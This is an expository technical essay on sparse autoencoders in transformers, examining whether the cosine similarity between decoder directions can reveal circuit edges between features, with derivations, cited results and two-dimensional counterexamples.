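# Whether decoder-direction similarity in sparse autoencoders reveals computational circuits

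## Sparse autoencoders, decoder directions and circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activations of a larger network into simpler parts called features. Each feature has a decoder direction, a vector added to the activation whenever the feature is active. Explaining how a model arrives at an output requires knowing which features affect which others, as well as what the features are. The usual methods for finding these effects take a lot of data and computation. Comparing decoder directions takes very little of either, so researchers have tried to infer relations between features from the angles between their directions. Whether this works depends on what an SAE learns, what counts as a circuit, and which relation between features is being inferred.

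### From the residual stream to features

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these vectors pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. Each layer "reads" the vector through a linear projection, computes an output, and "writes" that output by adding it to the vector. The running total, which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. Earlier layers affect later ones through this stream, which does no processing of its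 own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer cancels it.

A single neuron in such a network often stands for more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). The set of directions is then overcomplete, meaning it has more members than the space has dimensions. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions, and an SAE is a tool for finding them. An early demonstration, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, broke down a layer of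 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features.

Write $x$ for one activation vector, say the residual stream at one token after one layer. The SAE first computes an activation $h_j$ for every feature $j$ and then rebuilds $x$ from the features that came out active:

$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{j} h_j\, d_j .$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one threshold-like constant per feature, and $\sigma$ is the function that makes the result sparse. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, it sets every negative entry to zero; if it is TopK, it keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Column $j$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_j$, is the decoder direction of feature $j$. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, written $e_j$, is its encoder direction.

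For example, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, a transformer whose input is a list of the genes expressed in a single cell instead of text. Its residual stream has 1,152 dimensions. Kendiukhov trained an overcomplete TopK SAE at each of the 18 layers, with 4,608 features (four per dimension) and 32 active at a time. The offset $b$ was the average activation over the training set. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, also allow dictionaries smaller than the input, and treat SAEs as a form of compression.

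Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. TopK enforces sparsity by construction, while the older method, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as typical, adds an $L_1$ penalty proportional to the sum of the activations $|h_j|$. In both cases the objective covers one activation vector at a time, at one place in the model, and has no term for what later layers do with $x$. So if decoder directions carry information about downstream computation, that information comes from how the model's activations are arranged.

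The SAE's reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, is also incomplete. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) write $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$, where the error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the features fail to capture. In their SAEs, it accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance in $x$. Even a good map of relations between features therefore covers only the part of $x$ that the SAE reconstructs.

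The encoder and the decoder do different jobs, and a lot turns on this. The inner product $e_j \cdot (x - b)$, together with the constant and the competition inside $\sigma$, decides whether feature $j$ is active and how strongly. The decoder direction has no part in that decision; it only fixes what the feature contributes once it is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) draws out an awkward consequence: an SAE can learn a decoder direction in exactly the right place while the paired encoder direction almost never wins the TopK competition. On paper the dictionary then contains the feature, and in practice the feature hardly ever fires. (O'Neill and Bui tie the two sets of weights together, which closes this gap by force, but most of the SAEs at issue here keep them separate.)

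### Measuring the angle

The decoder cosine of two features is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when their directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, the vectors $u = (1, 2, 2)$, $v = (2, 1, 2)$ and $w = (2, -2, 1)$ each have length 3. The inner product of $u$ and $v$ is $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$, so their cosine is $8/9$, about 0.89. The inner product of $u$ and $w$ is $2 - 4 + 2 = 0$, so their cosine is 0. The cosine of $v$ and $w$ is $4/9$, about 0.44. Since $v$ is similar to both $u$ and $w$, clustering by pairwise similarity can put all three in one group even though $u$ and $w$ are orthogonal.

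Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length one during training (unit normalisation), in which case the cosine equals the inner product.

One can also take the cosine of decoder directions from different layers, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Decoder directions from SAEs on layer 7, layer 8 and the output of layer 8's MLP, for example, are all vectors in the same space.

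### Circuits and edges

The word "circuit" comes from Olah and colleagues, who defined it as a computational subgraph of a network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges between them. In the image classifier they studied, the edge weights are stored in the network and can be looked up. For example, a neuron that detects curves takes its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

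SAE features in a transformer have no such stored weights between them. Researchers typically train a separate SAE for each layer, and an attention layer and a nonlinear MLP stand between a feature at one layer and a feature at the next. Elhage and colleagues offer a partial substitute called virtual weights. Multiplying the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one shows how much the later layer reads what the earlier layer wrote. For features, the analogous quantity is the dot product of an upstream decoder direction and a downstream encoder direction, $e_j \cdot d_i$. This product compares an output with an input, whereas a decoder cosine compares two outputs. Even the virtual weight covers only the direct path through the residual stream and leaves out whatever the layers in between compute.

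It is therefore safer to define an edge causally, as running from feature A to feature B if changing A changes B. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) describes the counterfactual for features in adjacent layers: how much the later feature would change on average, over inputs where both features are active, if the earlier feature's output were set to zero and everything else were held constant.

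*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a clear example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the paper's analysis, a group of features for Dallas activates a group for Texas, and a group for the word "capital" activates a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin". To check this, the researchers pushed the Dallas features below zero. The Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, but "say a capital" barely changed. The circuit therefore has an edge from Dallas to Texas but none from Dallas to "say a capital", although all of these features belong to it. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about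 Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces the model's MLP neurons instead of reconstructing a single activation. Circuits made of ordinary SAE features look much the same. Marks and colleagues traced one in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, for sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features in the circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the intervening clause and help carry that information to the end of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form.

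### The case for reading circuits off the decoder

Causal tests of this kind take a lot of compute at scale. Even for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, the SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used have 24,576 features at each of 12 layers, which makes more than six billion pairs in adjacent layers alone. Statistics on activations take less compute than interventions but still need data. Kendiukhov's stored activations for Geneformer, from 2,000 cells, came to 336 gigabytes. Comparing decoder directions requires only the decoder matrix, which is part of the trained SAE. For 4,608 features, a single matrix multiplication computes all of the about 10.6 million pairwise cosines in seconds on an ordinary computer, without running the model on any input.

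Decoder cosine similarity is easy to compute, and there is also reason to expect it to be meaningful. A decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the activation, so a high cosine between two features means that they write in similar directions, as Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. Later layers read the residual stream through linear projections, and a projection that picks up one direction will tend to pick up another nearly parallel to it. Information also persists in the stream, so if a feature at one layer and a feature at the next have almost the same direction, the obvious guess is that the later one is active because the earlier one's contribution is still there.

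In its strongest form, the inference is that features which write in similar directions take part in the same computation, so one can recover a model's circuits from the geometry of its SAE decoders. This requires both that high similarity implies a computational link and that linked features have high similarity. If the second claim is false, the method will miss some links, and it would miss Dallas → Texas if those two groups of features wrote in different directions. Few researchers would defend the strongest form as stated, but papers that infer feature lineage from weights rely on something close to it. For example, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) multiplies the decoder weights of one layer's SAE by the encoder weights of another's and describes the resulting matrix as revealing which features are "ancestors"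 of which. Because this product includes the encoder, it is closer to a virtual weight than to a decoder cosine, but "ancestor" is still a causal word for something computed without an intervention.

### Same feature, same group, or one driving the other

Much of the disagreement about decoder similarity is about what the similarity is supposed to establish. It could indicate at least three relations.

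Decoder cosine similarity can help identify whether two features are the same, either as near-duplicates in one dictionary or when SAEs on neighbouring layers each learn a feature for, say, the word "panic". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses it to measure redundancy, and argues that encoder similarity would be the wrong choice because it can reflect shared sparsity constraints instead of shared meaning. This is the most natural use of decoder similarity, but the measure compares only what features add, not when they fire. Two features could add the same vector while one is active in legal texts and the other in scientific ones, and whether they count as one feature depends on how much weight one gives to that difference.

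The features might instead belong to the same group. Among Kendiukhov's features, one responds most strongly to genes involved in mitosis and another to genes involved in DNA replication and repair. These are different features, but a biologist would associate both with the cell cycle. Researchers usually look for such groups by checking which features are active on the same inputs. But "group" can also mean features that share a topic or have the same effect on the output, and these definitions can produce different groups.

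One feature might also drive the other, as the Dallas feature drives the Texas feature. This is the relation that makes a circuit, and unlike the other two, it runs one way. Cosine similarity can't show which way, because $\cos(d_i, d_j) = \cos(d_j, d_i)$. The order of the layers shows which way any influence would have to run, since a later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single pass at the same token, but it doesn't show whether there is any influence. Balcells and colleagues say that none of their similarity measures, which are computed from activations, can show that one feature contributes causally to another. Droste and colleagues make the same point about decoder cosine. It does not test whether two features are active on the same tokens, whether one changes the other, or whether the effect depends on what was already in the residual stream.

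Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Two duplicates in the same SAE may be the same feature for practical purposes, but neither drives the other, because the SAE computes both from the same $x$ in a single step. The Dallas and "say a capital" features share a circuit but have no edge between them. A feature can also drive another that has an unrelated meaning and an orthogonal decoder direction. The relations sometimes coincide, most simply when the residual stream carries a feature unchanged from one layer to the next. The two copies are then the same feature, and removing the earlier one would normally weaken the later one. Such cases make the strong inference look more reliable than it may be, because similarity and causation occur together there for a reason that has little to do with computation. Weight comparisons, co-activation counts, ablations and attribution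 scores can each provide evidence about how features relate, but interpreting any of them requires knowing which of the three relations it measures.

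## Why decoder directions come out nearly orthogonal

Almost all the pairwise cosines in a typical SAE decoder are close to zero. Most of this is expected by chance, because random directions in a space with a thousand dimensions are already nearly orthogonal. The trained decoders discussed below are, if anything, slightly less orthogonal than random directions. Researchers sometimes attribute the near-orthogonality to something built into SAEs, or to the model arranging its features efficiently, but most of it can be explained without either.

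### What unit normalisation does

Unit normalisation fixes every decoder direction at length one, which prevents training from lowering the $L_1$ penalty on the summed activations just by rescaling features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024), for example, trains standard SAEs on GPT-2 Small with this penalty. Suppose feature $j$ in such an SAE fires with strength 6 and has a decoder direction of length one. Dividing its encoder weights and bias by 100 reduces the activation to 0.06, and multiplying the decoder direction by 100 restores the contribution $h_j d_j$ exactly. The reconstruction is unchanged, but the penalty on this feature is a hundred times smaller. Without normalisation, nothing limits the scaling factor, so training could push the whole penalty towards zero without making any feature fire less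 often.

An SAE doesn't need the constraint if its loss penalises $h_j \lVert d_j \rVert$ instead of $h_j$, because that product stays the same when the activation shrinks and the column grows by the same factor. TopK SAEs don't penalise the size of activations, so this rescaling wouldn't lower their loss either. Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs on squared error alone and still rescaled every column to length one after each gradient step. This is reasonable because a TopK SAE keeps only the features with the largest activations, and with unit columns the size of an activation equals the length of the vector that the feature would add.

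None of this changes an angle. The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, and normalisation only slides each column along its own ray, so the cosines just before and just after it are identical. (Later gradients may differ because of it, so it could affect the angles indirectly, but nothing in the constraint rewards wide angles over narrow ones.)

Decoder directions can also come out nearly parallel. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs to sort a model's reasoning into categories. The researchers planned to treat low decoder cosines as evidence that the categories were independent, but the cosines were consistently near 1.0 across SAE configurations, and they switched to a different measure. Rescaling the decoder columns to unit length would not have changed these cosines.

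Kendiukhov's description of the Geneformer decoders as "quasi-orthogonal by design" is hard to accept as an explanation. The design consists of a squared-error loss, a TopK rule and a rescaling step, none of which explicitly involves the angle between two decoder columns.

### What random directions look like

Take two independent random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. (Without a subscript, $d$ is the number of dimensions; $F$ is the number of features.) Only the angle between the vectors matters, so one can rotate the space until the second vector points along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the first vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to one, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average square of the first coordinate is $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which makes the mean zero:

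$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] = 0, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\cos) = \frac{1}{d}.$$

For large $d$ the cosine follows a normal curve closely, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

Geneformer has 1,152 dimensions, which gives a baseline of 0.024. Kendiukhov measured a mean absolute cosine of 0.033 to 0.040, depending on the layer, and called the orthogonality excellent. Kendiukhov also studied scGPT, a second model of single-cell gene expression, with 512 dimensions and 2,048 features per SAE. Its baseline is 0.035, and the measured values range from 0.038 to 0.049.

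All of these values are tiny. A cosine of 0.040 corresponds to an angle about 2.3 degrees short of a right angle. But the Geneformer values are 40 to 70% above what random directions would give, and the scGPT values are 8 to 39% above. Chance can't explain these differences, because a random dictionary of Geneformer's size has about 10.6 million pairs of directions, and the mean over that many pairs would vary only around the fifth decimal place.

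Relative to random directions, scGPT's dictionaries are more orthogonal than Geneformer's. scGPT's features look less orthogonal in the raw figures, mostly because the model has fewer dimensions.

A rough measure of the excess is the number of dimensions in which random directions would produce the measured values. Solving the formula for $d$ gives about 400 to 585 for Geneformer and 265 to 440 for scGPT, assuming the cosines are still roughly normally distributed. The columns behave as if they were scattered over a smaller space than the one they are in. This fits badly with Kendiukhov's suggestion that the features spread nearly uniformly over the hypersphere, but better with the same paper's finding that the 50 leading axes of Geneformer's activations, about 4% of the total, explain 31 to 38% of the variance. The dictionary has to reconstruct these activations, so its columns plausibly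 concentrate along the same axes.

### Why the signed mean says little

Kendiukhov also gives a much smaller number, a mean pairwise cosine of 0.0007. This has to be the signed mean, in which positive and negative cosines cancel. It looks like strong evidence of orthogonality, but it depends on only one property of the dictionary. For unit columns, squaring the length of their sum gives

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = F + \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(d_i, d_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \overline{\cos} = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_i d_i \big\rVert^2 - F}{F(F-1)}.$$

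For a fixed number of unit-length decoder columns, the signed mean of their pairwise cosine similarities depends only on the length of their sum. If 2,304 columns pointed along one axis and another 2,304 pointed the opposite way, the sum would be zero and the signed mean about −0.0002, even though every pair would be parallel or opposite. With 4,608 features, a signed mean of 0.0007 implies that the columns add up to a vector about 140 long, whereas random directions would typically give about 68 and identical ones 4,608. The columns therefore lean slightly in a common direction, but the signed mean barely constrains the angles between individual pairs.

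### The floor under the squared cosines

An overcomplete dictionary can't be exactly orthogonal, since at most $d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can all be at right angles. There is a lower limit on how small the cosines can be on average, and it is easiest to state for their squares. Put all the cosines into an $F \times F$ matrix, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to $F$, but at most $d$ of them differ from zero, because the columns live in $d$ dimensions. The squares of $d$ numbers that add up to $F$ must total at least $F^2/d$, and the squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the $F$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries gives

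$$\frac{1}{F(F-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(d_i,d_j) \;\geq\; \frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

This is a version of the Welch bound, a 1974 result about how far apart a set of signals can be. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet it exactly. Each pairwise cosine is −1/2, so each square is 1/4, which is also what the formula gives for $F = 3$ and $d = 2$. For Geneformer, the lower bound on the mean squared cosine is 0.00065, and its square root is 0.0255. Random directions give $1/1152$, about 0.00087, and its square root is 0.0295. The root mean square can't be smaller than the mean absolute value, so for Geneformer's decoders it is at least 0.033, which is above both square roots.

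How close a dictionary comes to the floor looks like a natural measure of how well training has arranged it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, argue that it isn't. They start from the problem of reading one feature out of an activation that contains several. The obvious way is to take the inner product with $d_i$, and the interference from another active feature is then proportional to $\cos(d_i, d_j)$. But one can also choose a different vector that still responds with strength one to feature $i$ and less to the others. The smallest total squared interference that such a vector can achieve is $1/\ell_i - 1$, where

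$$\ell_i = d_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_j d_j d_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} d_i$$

is the leverage of feature $i$. Leverage is low when the other columns crowd the directions that $d_i$ occupies, and it reaches one when no combination of the others can reproduce any part of what is distinctive about $d_i$. The leverages of all the features always add up to $d$, so their average is $d/F$.

Under this best linear readout the average interference obeys the same floor, and the ratio of the two is

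$$R = \frac{d}{F(F-d)}\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{\ell_i} - F\Big).$$

$R$ equals one exactly when every feature has the same leverage. For example, in a dictionary with four features per dimension, the average leverage is 0.25. If half the features have leverage 0.2 and the other half 0.3, $R$ is about 1.06.

Random directions have nearly equal leverages, so they reach the floor without training. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random dictionaries with the same shapes as real ones, and all had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. This holds for the best readout, but not for the raw cosines. With four features per dimension, the mean squared cosine of random directions is still a third above the floor, though the gap shrinks as the dictionary gets larger. Near-floor geometry is therefore expected even in an untrained dictionary.

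Trained dictionaries were further away. All 40 of the published matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured were above their random counterparts, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The paper describes all 40 as sparse autoencoders in its introduction, but as 24 SAE decoders and 16 matrices from the MLP layers of a single model in its abstract. The abstract is almost certainly right, because the description of the experiments includes the MLP matrices of LFM2.5-350M as a separate comparison. That leaves 24 matrices as evidence about SAEs, which is still a fair number.

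The paper tests whether fitting an SAE would produce this unevenness on any data. It uses two sets of SAEs released by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. Both sets were trained in the same way on the same text, one for the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other for a copy of it with random weights. The ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy and higher in all ten layers of the trained model, ranging from 1.0105 at layer 3 to above 1.03. So most of the excess comes from what the model has learned, although the small excess that remains on the random copy suggests that fitting the SAE or the text itself also contributes. The test covers only one pair of small models.

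The ratio depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer. For Pythia-160M, making the dictionary sixteen times wider raised it from 1.0674 to 1.0734.

Unlike the cosine, leverage depends on the lengths of the columns, and Borobia and colleagues rescale every column to length one before measuring it. They attribute another result, a ratio of 18.6 to 32.3 in small networks they trained with an ordinary squared-error loss, to columns of very unequal length, so it is weak evidence about angles. Even with unit columns, features that never fire still affect the leverage of other features, so two SAEs that do the same thing can get different scores if one has more of these dead features.

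### How training choices change the angles

SAEs with the same normalisation can have quite different angles between their decoder directions, as we would expect if normalisation doesn't set those angles. The differences are clearest in the cosine between each feature and the most similar other feature in its dictionary, its nearest neighbour.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on the angles between decoder directions. Comparing all pairs at every training step would take too long, so the method randomly splits the features into chunks of 8,192 at each step. It finds the highest cosine between each feature and any other in its chunk, squares it, and adds the average to the loss with a weight of 0.25. The paper compares the resulting SAE with three that lack this term: a ReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE (which applies the TopK rule across a whole batch of inputs),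 and a Matryoshka SAE (which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size). All of them had about 70 features active at a time.

| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine, Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | Nearest-neighbour cosine, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.784 | 0.517 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.843 | 0.327 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.811 | 0.149 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.836 | 0.107 |

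Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Each feature in these dictionaries has some 65,000 others to compare with. If the directions were random, the highest of those cosines would typically be a little over four standard deviations, or around 0.09. In OrtSAE, the cosine between nearest neighbours is close to that. In BatchTopK, it is about 17 standard deviations from zero, which no random dictionary would produce.

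The penalty lowers the explained variance on Gemma only slightly, from 0.843 to 0.836. Its effect depends on how often it applies to a given pair of features. In experiments on another layer of Gemma, splitting the features into 64 chunks instead of 4 meant that near neighbours rarely landed in the same chunk, and the nearest-neighbour cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.20. The Matryoshka result is perhaps more interesting, because that SAE achieves most of the reduction in similarity without any loss term for angles.

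This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer circuits from decoder similarity. All four SAEs in each comparison were trained on the same layer of the same model, and the choice of SAE doesn't change the model's computation. Yet a rule that links features whenever their cosine exceeds 0.3 would probably find many links in the BatchTopK dictionary and few in OrtSAE's. The dictionaries also contain different features, so the rule isn't being applied to the same pairs. For example, Korznikov and colleagues show a BatchTopK feature for the word "Queen" that is approximately the sum of two OrtSAE features, one for the word and one for royal titles. But the links would still depend on which decomposition the researcher chose.

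Braun and colleagues found a related effect in 2024 by changing what the SAE has to reproduce. They trained end-to-end SAEs by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and minimising the difference between the resulting output and the original one. Like standard SAEs, these have unit columns and an $L_1$ penalty. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the standard SAE's average nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.166 higher than that of an end-to-end SAE with a similar effect on the model's performance. It was only 0.04 higher than that of a variant that also has to match the activations of later layers.

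Braun and colleagues interpret the closer neighbours as a sign of feature splitting, where an SAE divides one feature into several more specific ones with similar directions. On this view, some of the fine distinctions in a standard dictionary help rebuild the activations but make little difference to the model's output. If so, a high cosine may indicate a pair of features whose difference barely affects that output. However, retraining the pure end-to-end SAEs from a different random start gives quite different features, which isn't the case for the standard SAE or the in-between variant. The wider angles therefore don't show that the method has found the one correct dictionary.

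In the comparison on GPT-2 Small, the nearest-neighbour cosine within each type of SAE tended to rise as the number of working features fell, which suggests that larger dictionaries are not simply more crowded. Braun and colleagues suspect that sparsity matters more than the number of working features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) supports this with toy data in which the true features are known. Its BatchTopK SAEs had the lowest pairwise cosines when the number of features active at a time matched the true number. With too many or too few active, each decoder direction became a mixture of several true features, and mixtures that share features have higher cosines.

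Decoder directions within a recognisable family of features can be somewhat similar in one SAE and nearly orthogonal in another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines features that respond to words beginning with "a", or with "a" and a particular second letter. Among 22 of these features, the median cosine similarity was 0.1438 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.0084 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many features active at a time, so dictionary size may not be the whole reason for the difference. Whatever the cause, a search by decoder similarity might have found this family in the smaller SAE but would almost certainly have missed it in the larger one.

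A penalty can also act on groups of directions instead of pairs. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a second, smaller SAE to rebuild the decoder columns of the first, and penalises the first whenever its columns are easy to rebuild from a few shared parts. The paper measures success by how often features fire together, so it doesn't report how far the cosines moved. At the best setting, on GPT-2 Large, the average correlation between features' firing fell by 7.5%, but at the strongest setting it rose by 2.6 to 3.8%. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when their closeness reflects real structure in the data. If so, widening the angles between directions is not always an improvement and doesn't reliably make features fire more independently.

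### What an average can hide

The averages for Geneformer are taken over 10.6 million pairs per layer, almost all of which would be unrelated under any theory of circuits. Suppose every feature had five close neighbours, each with a cosine of 0.5, and all other directions were random. Each close pair involves two features, so there would be 11,520 such pairs, about 0.1% of the total. They would raise the mean absolute cosine from 0.0235 to 0.0240. A dictionary could therefore contain many tight clusters and still look nearly orthogonal on average.

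By the same arithmetic, raising the mean absolute cosine from 0.0235 to the 0.033 that Kendiukhov measured would take about 90 neighbours at a cosine of 0.5 for every feature. A few close relatives per feature can't explain a gap that large. A more likely cause is a broad tendency of the columns to point in certain directions more than others. The mean absolute cosine is informative about that tendency but nearly useless for finding out whether individual features have close neighbours.

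Borobia and colleagues give an extreme example, a dictionary made of several copies of the same $d$ orthogonal directions. Four copies in 1,152 dimensions make 4,608 columns, the same shape as a Geneformer SAE. Every feature then has three exact duplicates, and no readout can distinguish which of the four is active. Yet this dictionary meets the Welch floor exactly, and its mean absolute cosine is $3/4607$, or 0.0007, about 36 times lower than that of random directions.

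*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) examines close pairs of decoder directions across two SAEs on GPT-2, one with 768 features and the other with 1,536. Many features in the larger SAE have a close match in the smaller one, and many others have none. Where the decoder cosine is above 0.5, it tracks how similarly the two features activate, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. In this range, decoder cosine is a good substitute for comparing activations, and it takes less compute. The result doesn't establish this for pairs below 0.5. It also covers only matches between two SAEs on the same model, where a close pair is most likely to be one feature that both SAEs learned.

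## What decoder similarity implies mathematically

Closely matching decoder directions in two SAEs trained on the same activations can show that both learned the same feature, but they don't establish a circuit edge between features. Whether one feature changes another depends on the direction the earlier feature writes, how the layers in between transform it, and what the later feature's encoder detects. Decoder cosine similarity includes only the first of these. It compares that direction with the later feature's decoder direction, which doesn't affect whether the later feature fires.

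### Writing and reading

Let $u$ be a feature in an SAE at one layer and $t$ a feature in an SAE at a later layer. When $u$ is active with strength $h_u$, it contributes $h_u d_u$ to the residual stream $x$. The encoder of $t$ looks at the later stream $x'$ and computes a pre-activation, the number that the function $\sigma$ then keeps or sets to zero:

$$p_t = e_t \cdot (x' - b') + b_t .$$

Suppose first that the stream does not change between the two layers, so $x' = x$. Removing $u$ subtracts $h_u d_u$ from the stream, and $p_t$ changes by exactly $-h_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$.

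With layers in between, $x' = F(x)$ for some nonlinear function $F$. A small change $\delta$ in $x$ then changes $x'$ by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at $x$. Removing $u$ therefore gives

$$\Delta p_t \approx -h_u \; e_t \cdot J(x)\, d_u .$$

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, $F(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is everything the intervening layers add. The Jacobian of $x$ with respect to itself is the identity, so the effect per unit of $u$ splits into two terms:

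$$e_t \cdot J(x)\, d_u = e_t \cdot d_u + e_t \cdot J_g(x)\, d_u .$$

*SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely SAE features interact in toy language models, uses the same split for an MLP with a skip connection, adding the Jacobians of the two paths. The first term is the virtual weight. For a single MLP, the second is a sum over neurons:

$$e_t \cdot J_g(x)\, d_u = \sum_n \big(e_t \cdot w_n^{\text{out}}\big)\; \phi_n'(x)\; \big(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot d_u\big).$$

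Here $w_n^{\text{in}}$ and $w_n^{\text{out}}$ are the input and output weights of neuron $n$, and $\phi_n'(x)$ is the slope of its response on this input. A neuron contributes if its input weights overlap with $d_u$, its slope is nonzero, and its output weights overlap with the encoder direction of $t$. The neuron's input and output weights needn't be similar, so $t$ can have a direction unrelated to $d_u$. An edge like the one from Dallas to Texas probably works this way. If the two features are at different tokens, the virtual weight contributes nothing, because only attention moves information between tokens.

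The vector $d_t$ doesn't appear in any of these formulas. Attribution methods estimate the product of $e_t$, $J$ and $d_u$ instead.

The formula with $J$ is still an approximation, because a Jacobian describes small changes and removing a feature may be a large one. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this approximation on one MLP in Pythia-410M. They trained one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and penalised large entries in the Jacobian between the two sets of features. They then subtracted 1 from the activation of an input feature, where the median activation was 2.5, and compared the change in an output feature with the Jacobian's prediction. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Many of the nonlinear relationships were thresholds, flat on one side and linear on the other. These results support the approximation,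 but standard SAEs had fewer linear relationships than the penalised ones, and errors could build up over several layers.

In the same experiment, the penalty made the Jacobian much sparser with slightly worse reconstruction, although the MLP did not change. The edges between SAE features therefore depend on the choice of dictionary, as decoder cosines do, which is a problem for anyone looking for a model's true circuits in those features. Without the penalty, the Jacobian was only somewhat sparser for the trained model than for a copy with random weights. Farnik and colleagues conclude that a standard dictionary aligns only slightly with the computation.

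### Counterexamples in two dimensions

Let $d_u = (1, 0)$, with nothing between the two layers.

In one example, feature $u$ has decoder direction $d_u = (1, 0)$, and feature $t$ has decoder direction $d_t = (0, 1)$ and encoder direction $e_t = (0.8, 1)$. The decoder cosine is 0, so a search by decoder similarity would discard this pair. But $e_t \cdot d_u = 0.8$, so when $u$ fires with strength 5, it raises the pre-activation of $t$ by 4.

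If $d_t = (0.9, 0.436)$ and $e_t = (0, 2.294)$, the decoder cosine is 0.9. But $e_t \cdot d_u = 0$, so removing $u$ does not change $t$'s activation, however strongly $u$ fires. A search by decoder similarity would rank this pair near the top.

Both versions of $t$ work properly. In each, $e_t \cdot d_t = 1$ (up to rounding), so the encoder responds to the feature's own direction at full strength.

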